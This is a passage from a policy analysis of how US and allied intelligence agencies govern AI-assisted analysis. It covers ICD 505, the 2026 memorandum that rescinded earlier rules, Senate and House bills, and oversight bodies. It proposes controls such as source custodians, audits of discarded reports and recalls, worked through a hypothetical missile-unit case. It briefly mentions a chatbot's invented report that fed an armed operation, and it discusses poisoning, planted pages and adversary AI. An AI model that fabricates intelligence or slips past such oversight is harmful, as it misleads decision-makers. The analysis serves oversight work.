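People working without AI also miss reports. Participants told Hughes and colleagues that analysts already lack the time to look beyond the sources they consider most relevant, and don't make full use of open sources. AI could search more widely, point out unusual changes in a source's reporting and offer alternative explanations. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an agency that refuses to use AI could breach Britain's standard of comprehensive coverage. They cite a 2019 forecast that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year, but it comes from Deloitte, a consultancy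 that sells advice on technology.

AI could also challenge habits that colleagues share. A system searching Israeli military files in October 1973 might have found Siman-Tov's papers after his superior declined to forward them. But Hughes and colleagues also warn that a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching in the wrong place.

The case for AI is strongest when it adds to what people read. If an analyst opens her usual 100 reports and the system suggests 20 more that she would have ignored, the main drawback is the extra time she spends reading. If the system chooses all 120, it can also hide reports that she would have found without it.

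### Ways to design the review

The analyst could make her own judgment before she sees the AI's. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites MITRE research from 2004 in which the order of information alone shaped analysts' interpretations. Seeing the AI's answer first could have a similar effect. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of forcing people to think on 199 participants who were not analysts. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

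The West Point experiment doesn't show whether judging first helps, because every participant did. It does suggest that people who have committed to an answer may reject correct advice. Judging first also requires reading the evidence, so an agency should probably reserve it for key judgments. For those, the analyst could write down her estimate and main reason before opening the draft, then explain any change.

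Someone also has to sample the discarded reports, because judging first won't reveal a report that triage has already removed. A reviewer who knows that reports were discarded will expect them to be worthless, so the agency could mix 20 discards with 20 promoted reports, remove the rankings and ask her which ones deserve attention. At three minutes each, this would take two hours. A sample of 20 is far too small to estimate the error rate, but a single important report among the discards would be reason enough to look further.

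The agency could also give a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the AI draft, the question and access to the document store. If the draft says the missile unit will move and she concludes that it won't, the agency can compare the reports behind each conclusion. She is better placed than an ordinary reviewer to notice a bad framing or a missing report, if she does her own search and the question is neutral. If she starts from the passages the AI retrieved, her evidence will have the same omissions.

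A blind second review of 20 key judgments at two hours each would take 40 hours, or five shifts. Someone other than the first analyst also needs to settle any disagreements based on the evidence. Otherwise, the first analyst could simply overrule the second reviewer.

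## What do existing rules require, and who checks compliance?

The published US rules require intelligence agencies to trace, audit and label what their AI produces, but each agency decides how far this is practicable and mostly checks its own compliance. The rules don't specify who should settle a disagreement between two reviewers of an AI draft. They lost some of their content in June 2026, when the White House rescinded the memorandum they relied on.

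### Whether ICD 505 is still in force

ICD 505, the directive on AI for the US intelligence agencies, is probably still in force, but parts of it refer to a document that no longer is in force. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed the directive on January 17, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect President Trump's orders on diversity programmes.

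The directive takes its rules on risk from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and from a framework issued the same day. The framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others. One ban prohibited agencies from issuing finished analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of that.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework but probably not ICD 505. ICD 505's legal authority comes from the National Security Act, a later intelligence law and a standing executive order, not from Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 also requires agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance appears, which suggests that those policies stand until then.

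ICD 505 requires the agencies' risk framework to incorporate, "at a minimum," the restrictions and practices in Memorandum 25, and requires their impact assessments to be consistent with it. But Memorandum 25 has been rescinded. ODNI's chief AI officer had the power to add further restrictions and practices, and any that the officer adopted separately may still apply, but it isn't publicly clear whether there are any.

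The White House gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers, 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a replacement policy. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI. Public sources do not make clear whether they met these deadlines, and some of the new guidance was to go in a classified annex.

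The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects that the new memorandum removes guardrails and pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a more cautious turn by an administration that had given technology firms a fairly free hand. Both have a point. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing. It also forbids suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help keep an agency's test results valid. But it has no rules on citations, source descriptions or telling readers that AI wrote something, and the earlier ban on unlabelled AI analysis has gone.

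### What ICD 505 requires

Under ODNI's directive, each agency has to:

- appoint a chief AI officer
- assess the impact of its AI and keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance
- record each model in a central registry
- audit its AI periodically
- set up a way for users to report wrong outputs, and respond to the reports
- tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" what they receive
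- keep AI inputs and outputs traceable
- make sure that staff can challenge and reject what the AI recommends

These are binding duties, and several would help with the missile example. They are also narrower than they look.

The registry tracks "AI provenance", which means the history of the model, not of the information. An entry might show which model drafted the sentence about the missile unit, but not which reports the model had processed. ODNI's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains. Agencies may put their most sensitive models in separate registries, so the central one may not list every model.

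The audits must cover performance as well as compliance, which is better than checking only access logs. But the agency audits itself, at intervals it chooses, and the directive requires only that the agency's own staff be able to verify the results. It doesn't require anyone to count missed reports or unsupported citations.

Staff may use "malicious techniques" against their agency's AI only with advance approval from its chief AI officer. Planting false reports to see whether triage catches them would probably count as such a technique. The rule is sensible, since a planted report could end up in real intelligence, but analysts who distrust the system can't test it this way on their own initiative.

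The directive also requires an agency to give ODNI at least 30 days' notice if it expects to change a shared AI system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. An agency that swaps one company's model for another's might have to warn other agencies, but the directive doesn't require those agencies to repeat their own tests.

### Testing the exceptions

ICD 505 requires traceability "to the maximum extent practicable". When a model retrieves reports, this requirement could be read strictly, since an agency that kept no log of the passages entering the model's input would struggle to argue that logging was impracticable. When a model has been trained on the reports, the same wording excuses almost any failure to trace sources, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence back through the weights to the reports behind it.

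The duty has a bigger gap than the word "practicable", because it only covers the link between the AI's inputs and its outputs. If the inputs are the CIA's report and the allied service's report, an agency that linked the draft perfectly to both would have complied in full, even if the draft didn't show that both reports came from one clerk. ICD 505 says that AI should enable analysts to follow the older directives on analysis and sourcing "when relevant", but ICD 206 calls for the most original *usable* source, which may still be the report rather than the clerk.

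The duty to notify recipients has its own exception, which lets an agency withhold the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent notification. This is sometimes reasonable, for example when a notice would reveal that the agency can translate a rare dialect by machine. But the directive doesn't require the agency to record that it withheld a notice, so an inspector may have no list to check. The directive also doesn't define "substantially influenced". If AI chose the 50 reports an analyst read but she wrote every word herself, agencies might differ on whether to label the product.

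The false report about the Chinese ship suggests another problem, that the rules may not cover the person using the AI. Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, so ICD 505 may not have bound its analyst. The framework's ban on unlabelled AI analysis covered the Defense Department and was still in force that spring. It might not have applied either, because the report apparently drew on real intercepts as well as a chatbot's guess, and CNN's account doesn't say whether readers saw a warning.

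Waivers are the weakest part. An agency may waive a minimum risk practice for itself, and it then has three days to tell ODNI's chief AI officer. If it waives a test on Monday to start using a triage system at once, the system could be ranking reports for three days before ODNI is told by the Thursday deadline. The directive requires the chief AI officer to pass the waiver to ODNI's civil liberties officer but doesn't expressly allow either of them to cancel it. Since the June memorandum, if a minimum practice existed only in the rescinded framework, an agency may have nothing left to waive and therefore nothing to report.

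It is also uncertain who would receive the report. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* says that no statute establishes the post of chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and that it is unclear whether anyone currently holds it. ICD 505 makes that officer responsible for the waivers, the registry, the risk framework and most of the guidance, so if the post is vacant, no particular official is responsible for much of the directive.

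Under the directive, intelligence staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis they derive from AI, so an analyst can't blame the AI for mistakes. But the directive doesn't require the agency to give her enough time to check the draft, or access to the reports that the system discarded.

### Citing AI output

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI issued in 2024, supplements ICD 206 with rules for citing open-source material, including information that agencies buy. Analysts who cite the output of a generative AI tool must identify it as AI output in the citation.

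This rule is useful but limited. A chatbot may answer differently next time, so the analyst still needs to cite the web pages behind its answer. The standard also covers only open sources. If AI summarises three secret reports from the clerk, the analyst has only ICD 206 and the general duty to notify in ICD 505 as guidance.

### What the Senate bill would change

Two bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, came out of the Senate Intelligence Committee in May 2026. It is not binding unless it becomes law.

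Section 603 would put the standards of ICD 203 into statute, so a director of national intelligence could add to them but not contradict them. It would apply to products that use more than one type of intelligence, whether a person or an AI drafted them. An assessment of the missile unit that used the clerk and a satellite photograph would be covered. An assessment based only on three agents' reports might not be, because all three are human intelligence, even though circular reporting is easiest to miss in that kind of product.

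The same section would require most products to include a passage explaining their tradecraft, including the quality of the sources and the alternatives considered. This would improve on ICD 206, which makes the overall summary of sources optional. The bill exempts products of fewer than 300 words and anything for the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary written for the president. Brevity is a fair reason for these exemptions, but the second would leave the president without the explanation.

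Agency heads would also have to develop measures of how well their staff follow the standards, and use those measures to assess individual analysts. An AI checker could raise the scores by fixing the wording of drafts. The bill also requires products to draw on "all relevant information available" but does not define "available". A report that triage ranked 9,000th was available in the sense that it was in the store, so an analyst who missed it might breach the standard because of a ranking she never saw.

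Section 703 only tells the chief AI officers to "examine whether" the agencies should identify information that AI has generated or materially modified, and it sets no deadline. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) calls this a review of labelling policies, which sounds a little firmer than the section's wording.

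Section 706 is much stricter, but it covers only intelligence that could reasonably help with lethal targeting. Within 60 days of the law's enactment, the director of national intelligence would have to require a label that gives:

- the fact that AI was used
- the model or system
- the task it did
- someone who can answer questions about it

The label would have to stay visible to everyone who later handles the information on the agencies' systems. This would address much of what went wrong with the ship report, but the section might not have covered that report, because it was about boarding a ship and came from outside the 18 agencies. The missile unit's location would probably qualify for a label, while a report on a quarrel inside the ministry probably wouldn't, even if the same AI wrote both.

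Under Section 703, the director would have a year to review how AI agents prove their identity and obtain access to information, including whether someone can trace each action to a cleared person. Until then, no outside department could feed the agencies' information to its own agents. The director would then issue guidance, after considering measures such as logs of an agent's actions and inputs and a way to reverse unauthorised actions.

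The definition of an agent leaves out any system that only gives information or advice to a person. A program that deletes duplicate reports would count as an agent, but one that puts the clerk's report at the bottom of a list probably wouldn't, even though burying a report can do as much damage as deleting it. The section would also create a process for tracking incidents, but only those that compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That doesn't clearly cover a system that confidently makes something up when nobody has attacked it.

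Section 705 would give Congress earlier warning by requiring a classified report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on novel uses of AI that agencies are considering for the next year. The report would cover the risks, the tests already done, the tests still needed, and whether there is money for the remaining tests. The U.S. Senate text defines "novel" partly by whether a capability is already in an agency's inventory, so an agency might not have to report expanding an existing triage tool from one office to the whole building, even though many more intelligence reports would then depend on it.

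Section 708 would have IARPA study what happens when an adversary's AI interacts directly with the agencies' systems, using demonstrations in isolated test environments. This could produce the evidence on hidden instructions that agencies now have to take from public competitions. It is a research project that depends on funding, and it isn't aimed at human double agents whose reports an AI reads. Section 707 calls for a companion IARPA study of how AI could cause accidental escalation, including through judgments that neglect other explanations and uses too hurried for independent checking. The ship episode would make a good test case for that study.

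The bill would also remove an office that ICD 505 relies on. Under the directive, the intelligence community's chief data officer sets minimum standards for documenting AI training data. Section 303 would repeal that office's legal basis. The director could reassign the work, but the section doesn't name a successor. The repeal would come as the Pentagon plans to train commercial models on classified data. If an agency learns that a source was a fraud, it will need to know which models were trained on his reports.

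### The House bill and the state of both

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version on July 20, 2026. It would establish in law a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, expand the role of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and fund wider use of leading models. It would also give the community's inspector general law enforcement powers. The committee's summary lists no counterpart to the Senate's targeting labels or statutory analytic standards.

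The two bills fit together fairly well. The Senate version gives several jobs to a chief AI officer, a post with no basis in statute, and the House version would provide that basis. But the House Intelligence Committee describes the officer's job as coordination and strategy, so Congress would still have to specify in the final text whether the officer can stop a system.

Neither bill seems to have become law by the start of December 2026. Congress passed the fiscal 2025 intelligence act as part of that year's defence bill, and may do the same again. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and a spending dispute was an obstacle (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). Bills lapse if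 they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and could write different ones.

### Who can check in the United States

If someone suspects that a triage system is burying reports from the clerk's ministry, a checker must be able to see the reports and who is behind them, test the system, and make the agency fix any problems the tests reveal. No US body clearly has all three abilities.

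| Body | Can it see compartmented sources? | Can it test the system? | Can it compel correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's chief AI officer | Only with access to each compartment | Yes | Perhaps, with the agency head's support |
| ODNI's chief AI officer | Not automatically | Can set and review methods | Can add restrictions, but has no express power over waivers |
| Inspectors general | Usually, by law | Yes in principle, with the right staff | No, they recommend and report |
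| Analytic ombuds staff | Depends on the case | Not normally | No |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Partly, mostly through what agencies tell them | No | Indirectly, through money and law |

The agency's chief AI officer is closest to the system and should object if it is bad. But the officer is also supposed to spread AI through the agency, because ODNI says that agencies must oversee AI "to accelerate and increase its adoption". An officer can do both jobs honestly, but after spending a year persuading analysts to use a tool, will find it hard to announce that it has missed reports.

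Inspectors general are more independent. By law, the intelligence community's inspector general has direct access to the records the job requires. The director of national intelligence can block an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees. An inspector general's team could sample discarded reports or check citations against the source documents, if it had enough people with the right clearances and skills. It would then make recommendations, which the agency could decline.

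Federal News Network reports that Christopher Fox, who holds the post, told Congress that the lack of law enforcement authority had inhibited oversight. The House bill would give him the same powers as inspectors general in cabinet departments. Those powers would help him investigate a falsified test or a destroyed log, but would be of little use in measuring errors that don't involve misconduct. For that, he would need data scientists and a copy of the software.

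Analytic ombuds staff hear complaints that analysis is biased or breaks the standards. In January 2021, the community's ombudsman reported to the Senate that analysts had applied the standards differently to Russian and Chinese interference in the US election. But his report came after the analysis had gone out, and he couldn't order changes. Ombuds work also tends to start with a complaint, so it is likely to miss cases where an analyst never knew a report existed.

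The congressional committees have the most power and the least contact with the systems. By law, agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", though agencies must also take care over sensitive sources. Members can subpoena officials, cut a programme's funding or change the law. They don't test the systems themselves, so they depend on what the agencies tell them about error rates.

Senators disagree about whether S. 4615 would strengthen this oversight. The Senate committee approved it 14 to 3, and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said it enhanced oversight of AI (JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*). Ron Wyden, who voted against it, called the bill "a dramatic retreat for congressional oversight" (Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026)). His objections, which don't concern AI, are that the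 bill would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI and that it omits whistleblower protections included in earlier versions.

Warner is right about the AI sections, which would send Congress much more information. But Wyden's points matter for AI too. An agency's lawyers will help decide what "practicable" means, and the first person to notice a bad ranking will probably be an employee who has to decide whether it is safe to speak up. The bill does include one protection for such employees, which requires inspectors general to give security guidance within seven days to a whistleblower who plans to contact the committees.

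### Britain, Canada and Australia

Three close US allies have outside reviewers with stronger access in some respects, but these reviewers' binding powers mostly concern how information is collected and handled, not the quality of analysis.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers. The commissioner's inspectors can demand documents and access to the agencies' systems, and judges in the same office can refuse to approve a warrant. This is about as strong as intelligence oversight gets, but it covers whether an agency intercepted, kept and used information lawfully. An inspector could approve the handling of every intercept about the missile unit without checking whether the draft represents them correctly. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine policy and results, but it can only make recommendations,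 and ministers can withhold some sensitive information from it. Britain's standards for analysis are professional standards that the government sets for its own analysts.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine any national security activity in the federal government, and the law entitles it to almost all information except cabinet secrets. This wide remit suits AI triage because a report may pass through several departments. The agency has told ministers that it is reviewing how Canada's security bodies use and govern AI. Its findings don't bind the departments, and its past annual reports have complained about slow and indirect access to the records of Canada's signals intelligence agency. A separate intelligence commissioner can refuse certain authorisations, but these concern collection, cybersecurity and datasets. Canada also has a mandatory directive on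 automated government decisions, but it deals with administrative decisions, such as those on benefits or visas, and doesn't clearly cover the ranking of intelligence reports.

Australia's government-wide AI policy requires departments to name accountable officials and publish statements about their use of AI, but it exempts the intelligence agencies. The main outside check on those agencies is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who can compel testimony, take documents and enter agency premises, but whose recommendations aren't binding. The office has already examined whether Australia's assessment agencies keep their analysis independent and base it on the evidence, which involves reading finished products alongside the source material. The same kind of inquiry could cover an AI draft if the inspectors also had the system's logs and the reports it left out.

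## What further governance would be needed?

The published proposals would clarify who is responsible for an AI-assisted judgment and how an agency should test its tools. They do much less about two of the hardest problems in the missile example: discovering that two reports come from one clerk, and correcting everything that relied on him if he turns out to be a fraud. Both would need new controls, which would take up analysts' time and give spies another target.

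### Four published proposals

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes adding a paragraph on AI to ICD 203's standard of objectivity. The paragraph would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon also wants AI tools to keep facts apart from descriptions. For example, if a surveillance team watches a suspected spy, the tool should report that he ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street before it calls his driving evasive. The analyst can then consider whether the suspect is just a bad driver.

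ODNI's deputy director for mission integration, who is responsible for the analytic standards, would also set up a standing working group and a "pre-mortem", in which one committee would imagine how agencies will use an AI tool in a crisis and another would work out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. This would take few resources and is probably worth doing. But McMahon deliberately leaves the bulk processing that comes before analysis out of his paragraph, and he sets aside poisoning and prompt injection. He also concedes that an analyst may not know AI produced the findings she is using. She could therefore be accountable for a judgment that depends on a ranking she never saw.

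SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) is more ambitious. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, wrote it with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra. It recommends that managers of analysis in both countries build teams of people and machines, and update ICD 203 to state how far the people are accountable for what the machines do. Explanation requirements would vary with the risk. For high-impact uses, agencies would archive a model's training data and settings so that someone could later test its decisions.

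Where nobody can explain an AI's output, SCSP suggests treating the AI as a source, with a reliability rating based on its record and random spot checks of its inputs. This makes sense for a program that detects a pattern in satellite data, but not for a model that summarises the clerk's report, because listing the summary as a second source would be circular reporting. SCSP also expects that agencies could cut layers of management review once AI helps authors check their own sourcing. They could safely cut a layer that mostly corrects style, but they should keep one in which reviewers open the cited reports, given the poor results in public citation tests.

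The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) accompanies a study of the agencies' data strategy. The study identifies unresolved governance problems at each stage of handling intelligence data, ranks them by risk and recommends actions. Its findings could plausibly reach people able to act on them, because the university has a partnership with ODNI. In GovCIO Media & Research's *ODNI-UVA Partnership Develops Future Intelligence Workforce*, an ODNI official says the intelligence community's chief data officer will help collect questions from the agencies. The ranking can help them decide what to fix first, but somebody still needs the power and money to fix it, and the Senate bill would repeal the legal basis of the chief data officer's office.

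An opinion piece on AI assurance in The Cipher Brief offers practical steps for agencies and their contractors. It says they should list every use of AI, trace the data, run adversarial tests for each mission, monitor the tools afterwards and define what human reviewers must verify. Its best idea is to set thresholds in advance for pausing or removing a tool, because that decision is hard to make once everyone depends on the tool. The piece doesn't settle who could enforce a pause if the office using the tool objected.

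### Eight reports on one missile unit

Suppose it is April, and an analyst asks an AI system whether the missile unit will move to the coast in May. The agency holds eight relevant reports:

| Report | What it says | What the analyst doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CIA report from a ministry employee | The unit will move in May | He is the clerk |
| 2. Allied report from "an official" | The unit will move in May | The official is the same clerk |
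| 3. Satellite photograph | Workers are widening the coast road | Whether the work is for the unit |
| 4. Intercept of a transport office | It has booked heavy trailers for May | What they will carry |
| 5. Intercept in a compartment | The ministry has cancelled the move | That the report exists |
| 6. Web page | The unit will arrive in May | The ministry planted the page |
| 7. Report from a builder | Barracks on the coast are under repair | Who will live there |
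| 8. Report from a fuel supplier | The unit's present base has ordered fuel until September | Triage has put it near the bottom |

Suppose also that the analyst initially puts the chance of a move at 20%, and that reports 1, 2 and 6 would each be four times as likely if the move were real. Reports 3, 4 and 7 fit a move but also fit ordinary work, so the analyst can leave them out of the calculation. Without further controls, the AI drafts "Multiple sources indicate that the unit will very likely move in May."

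The next table shows how each control would affect the estimate. "Author's synthesis" marks a control, or part of one, that is not in any of the proposals.

| Control | What happens | Chance of a move | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reports 1, 2 and 6 count as three confirmations | 94% | |
| Provenance capture | Every report keeps its origin and wording | 94% | The Cipher Brief |
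| Dependence check | Reports 1 and 2 count once | 80% | Author's synthesis |
| Integrity label | The web page stops counting | 50% | Author's synthesis, adapted from Biba |
| Triage with an audit of discards | Report 8 returns | 33% | SCSP for random checks; author's synthesis for checking discards |
| Human review | A reviewer with more access finds report 5 | 11% | The Cipher Brief for defined duties; author's synthesis for the wider access |
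| Release | Each group of readers gets a version it may see | 11%, or no estimate | Author's synthesis, using existing rules on access |

The percentages depend on invented numbers, and several of these controls could fail in practice. A real analyst also would not get the corrections in such a convenient order.

Provenance capture starts when a report arrives. Software gives the report a permanent identifier and records its original words, who issued it, and who translated or shortened it. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by commercial intelligence practitioners for The Cipher Brief, describes a similar system in which every item carries its source and the analyst decisions that affected it. The practitioners also preserve each judgment unrevised so that someone can score it when the outcome is known, but they admit that they don't yet have a long record of results.

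ODNI's 2024 directive on data management, *ICD 504*, already requires common data tags on new electronic data, and on older data where practicable. Agencies could add fields for origin and trust to those tags. In the missile example, though, recording provenance leaves the estimate at 94%, because one trail ends at "a ministry employee" and the other at "an official".

### Checking for a shared source without naming it

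The dependence check needs a source custodian, a cleared officer outside the analytic team who has access to the sealed list of source names. The analyst sends the numbers of the six reports she has seen, which exclude 5 and 8. Without naming anyone, the custodian replies that 1 and 2 share a source, that 7 comes from someone else, and that the origin of 6 is unknown. The custodian must be allowed to answer "unknown", because a custodian under pressure might otherwise treat the absence of a match as proof of independence.

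Report 2 is difficult because only the allied service knows who its official is. Each service could have a custodian, and the two custodians could compare names in person for important cases. Software could compare the names faster by turning each one into a code with a secret key that both services hold, so that matching codes reveal a shared source. But if the ally had a staff list of the ministry, it could run all 2,000 names through the key and identify the CIA's sources there by matching the CIA's codes. The check would also miss a clerk who gave the two services different names.

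The custodian should ask how each source got his information, as well as who he is. If the clerk and a colleague both heard about the move from the same minister, they share one original source. If an adversary separately gives two people the same lie, as Britain did with Garbo and Brutus, the custodian may truthfully report two sources for it.

Each answer also reveals something about sources. If an analyst knows who supplied one report and learns that a second came from the same source, she knows who supplied both. With enough questions, she could sort a year of reporting by source. The custodian should therefore answer only about reports that support important judgments, and a second officer should review the log of questions. An inspector general could recheck some of the answers, since an agency that recruited a source may not want to learn that his information is second-hand.

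The closest existing mechanisms may be the Sensitive Review Board and the process for settling information-sharing disputes. Guidance on both dates from 2009 and is on the list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists. A board could rule on a refusal to answer, but it would probably be too slow for daily questions about pairs of reports.

### From the integrity label to release

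The web page gets a "doubtful" label because nobody can establish who wrote it or how the writer would know. The label has to stay with the claim when AI summarises it. A citation alone wouldn't help, because an analyst could follow the standard for citing open and commercial sources that Federal News Network reported on and still cite a planted page. If the ministry had placed the story in a respected newspaper, the label might have been "trusted" and the estimate would have stayed at 80%.

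Triage ranks the fuel supplier's report near the bottom because it doesn't mention a move. An auditor finds it in a random sample of discards, though a small sample could easily miss it. The report shows fuel orders through September, which are, say, twice as likely if the unit is staying, so the estimated chance of a move falls from 50% to 33%. Practitioners at SCSP's workshops also wanted to keep some loosely relevant reports in circulation because analysts build expertise by reading them. An agency could serve both purposes by putting a few random discards in each analyst's queue.

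Information about the cancelled move is in a compartment that neither the analyst nor her AI system can search. Giving the system access would risk what The Cipher Brief warns about, a tool summarising sources that its user isn't allowed to see. Giving a second reviewer access is safer. The reviewer reads report 5, which is four times as likely if the move is cancelled as if it is going ahead, and stops the draft. She can't tell the analyst why, so a senior official with access to both sets of reports has to settle the wording.

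It is then hard to decide what to release. Readers with access to the compartment can receive the 11% estimate and the intercept behind it. Sending everyone else the 33% estimate would knowingly give them a worse answer, but if the agency sends them the 11% estimate without the evidence, a leak could alert the ministry that someone has learned of the cancellation. The intercept's owner might approve a sentence such as "The available reporting does not support a judgment that the unit will move." Otherwise the agency should withhold the version for readers without access. Warning the ally is harder still, because telling it that its official isn't an independent source would reveal that the CIA has recruited him too.

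### Recalling everything that relied on a source

Agencies already withdraw bad reports, but a notice about one report may not reach the products built on it. In the Curveball case, nobody had attached the fabricator notice to the fabricator's report. A recall would follow the links in the source map to withdraw every product that relied on the discredited person. This proposal is also the author's synthesis.

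Suppose the agency learns in July that the clerk invented his reports. Four products cite report 1, the CIA report. Three others cite only report 2, and five later ones cite one of those seven. A search for report 1's number finds only the first four products. A full recall finds all 12, but only if the custodian has recorded that both reports came from the clerk.

Software can find the 12 products that used the clerk's report, but an analyst then has to decide which of their judgments still hold. One product's estimate of 11% would fall to about 3% without the report, so the product needs a correction but its conclusion stands. The agency has to withdraw any product that predicted the move based only on the clerk's report. It also has to contact everyone who opened the 12 products or heard them in a briefing, and trace any AI summaries made from them.

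Models trained on the clerk's reports are a bigger problem, because they may contain no record to delete in a recall. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) asks how rules designed for databases can apply to systems that don't work like databases. Those rules come from Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on US intelligence activities, and ODNI began to address the mismatch in interim guidance in November 2024. With SCSP's archive of training data, the agency could at least identify the affected models and stop using them on that subject until it had retrained them. Keeping reports from a single unverified agent out of training would be simpler.

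An adversary could also abuse the recall by making a genuine source look like a fraud, which would remove true reports from circulation just before they were needed. The agency should therefore suspend and mark the products instead of deleting them. If Israel had concluded after the 1973 war that Marwan was a double agent and deleted his documents, historians on both sides of that question would have had much less evidence to work with.

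### Different permissions for different consequences

A bad search result wastes an analyst's afternoon, while a bad target can kill people. SCSP calls for graduated thresholds without assigning permissions to particular uses. The four levels here are the author's synthesis:

| Use | What AI may do | What has to happen first | What a crisis can postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search assistance | Suggest reports beyond those the analyst already reads | Access checks and logging | Audits of the suggestions |
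| Drafting | Write text and attach citations | A named analyst opens every report behind a key judgment | Checks on minor claims |
| Warning | Alert analysts immediately, but never cancel a person's warning | An analyst reads the original reports before the alert goes further | The custodian's answer and full sourcing |
| Support for lethal decisions | Point to evidence, but never be the only basis | A custodian's check, recent independent evidence and a second reviewer who can stop the product | None of these checks |

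The light controls on search assistance are enough only while the search tool adds to what analysts would read anyway. If its ranking determines everything an analyst sees, the ranking should have to meet the same requirements as the work it is used for.

Warning systems have to tolerate more false alarms, because a late warning may be worthless. An AI that notices twenty launchers leaving their base should alert the duty analyst within seconds. It shouldn't be able to close an alert that a person has raised, because one gatekeeper can easily stop a correct warning, as Siman-Tov's superior did in 1973.

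Under the strict rule for lethal decisions, if a missile is about to launch and a commander can't wait for a custodian to check names, he could still act on radar or other direct evidence under his ordinary authority. But he couldn't describe an unchecked AI product as verified intelligence, which matters both for the decision and for any later inquiry.

A product's use can change after release. An analyst may write a background note on the missile unit in April, and a planner may use it to choose targets in May. Permission should therefore apply to each use, and the planner should have to request the stricter checks. The false report about the Chinese ship went from a chatbot query to an armed operation without anyone enforcing such a step.

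### What the controls would cost

The custodian, the second reviewer and the intercept's owner might together delay the missile assessment by a day. That delay is acceptable if the assessment is written in April about a move expected in May, but far too long if the launchers are already on the road. An agency could release an urgent warning in two stages, first marked to show that nobody has yet checked whether its sources are independent, then again with the results of that check.

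The workload is manageable only if the agency is selective. If it checks 20 key judgments a day, the custodian needs five hours, at 15 minutes each, and the blind second reviews take another 40. That is nearly six people's work, not counting the time to read discards or handle recalls. Automating style reviews, as SCSP wants to do, could free some of that time.

The custodian's list would put many secrets in one place, though it need not hold more than collectors' files already do. Each agency should keep its own list on a system that analysts can't reach. Attackers' tools spread quickly. Artex, the tool suspected in the November 2026 breach of an unclassified intelligence system, had been public only since July and was originally meant to help organisations defend themselves, according to WPXI. Isolating the lists would help against such tools but not against a dishonest custodian, so two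 officers should have to approve any export of names.

Dependence on AI companies would remain. A federal statute already calls for policies on outside suppliers' tools, including audit documentation and ways to track linked systems when a model changes, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*. The law also requires an annual review of the policies and applies them as far as possible to public models on classified networks, according to Congress.wiki's copy. It makes the intelligence community's chief AI officer responsible for the testing standards, but that post may be vacant.

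An agency should own its source map, logs and test cases in a format that any model can use, and keep a second company's model tested and ready. If the map works only with one supplier's software, the agency can't leave that supplier, even with good documentation. These measures are expensive. If five systems each get three model updates a year, the agency has 15 rounds of testing to run, and a spare model for each system could double that. SCSP asks agencies to budget for several updates a year, but the budget also has to cover the tests.

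The pressure to waive every check in a crisis may be the hardest problem to control. Adversaries gain most from a lie during a crisis, so the checks matter more then. A workable rule would make each waiver expire after 24 hours unless a second official renews it, automatically send a copy to the inspector general, and visibly mark every product the waiver affected. Like the custodian, this rule is the author's synthesis. It wouldn't stop a determined director, but it would record who had skipped which check.

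### Whether slow adoption is more dangerous

The case against such governance is that intelligence failures also come from what people don't read. SCSP argues that when analysts collate evidence by hand, they are more likely to miss the one report that contradicts their argument. It describes a real dilemma in which an agency that uses AI may act on a pattern nobody can verify, while one that refuses may never see the pattern. SCSP also warns that preparing only for today's models would let foreign rivals get ahead, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has made much the same case for moving fast.

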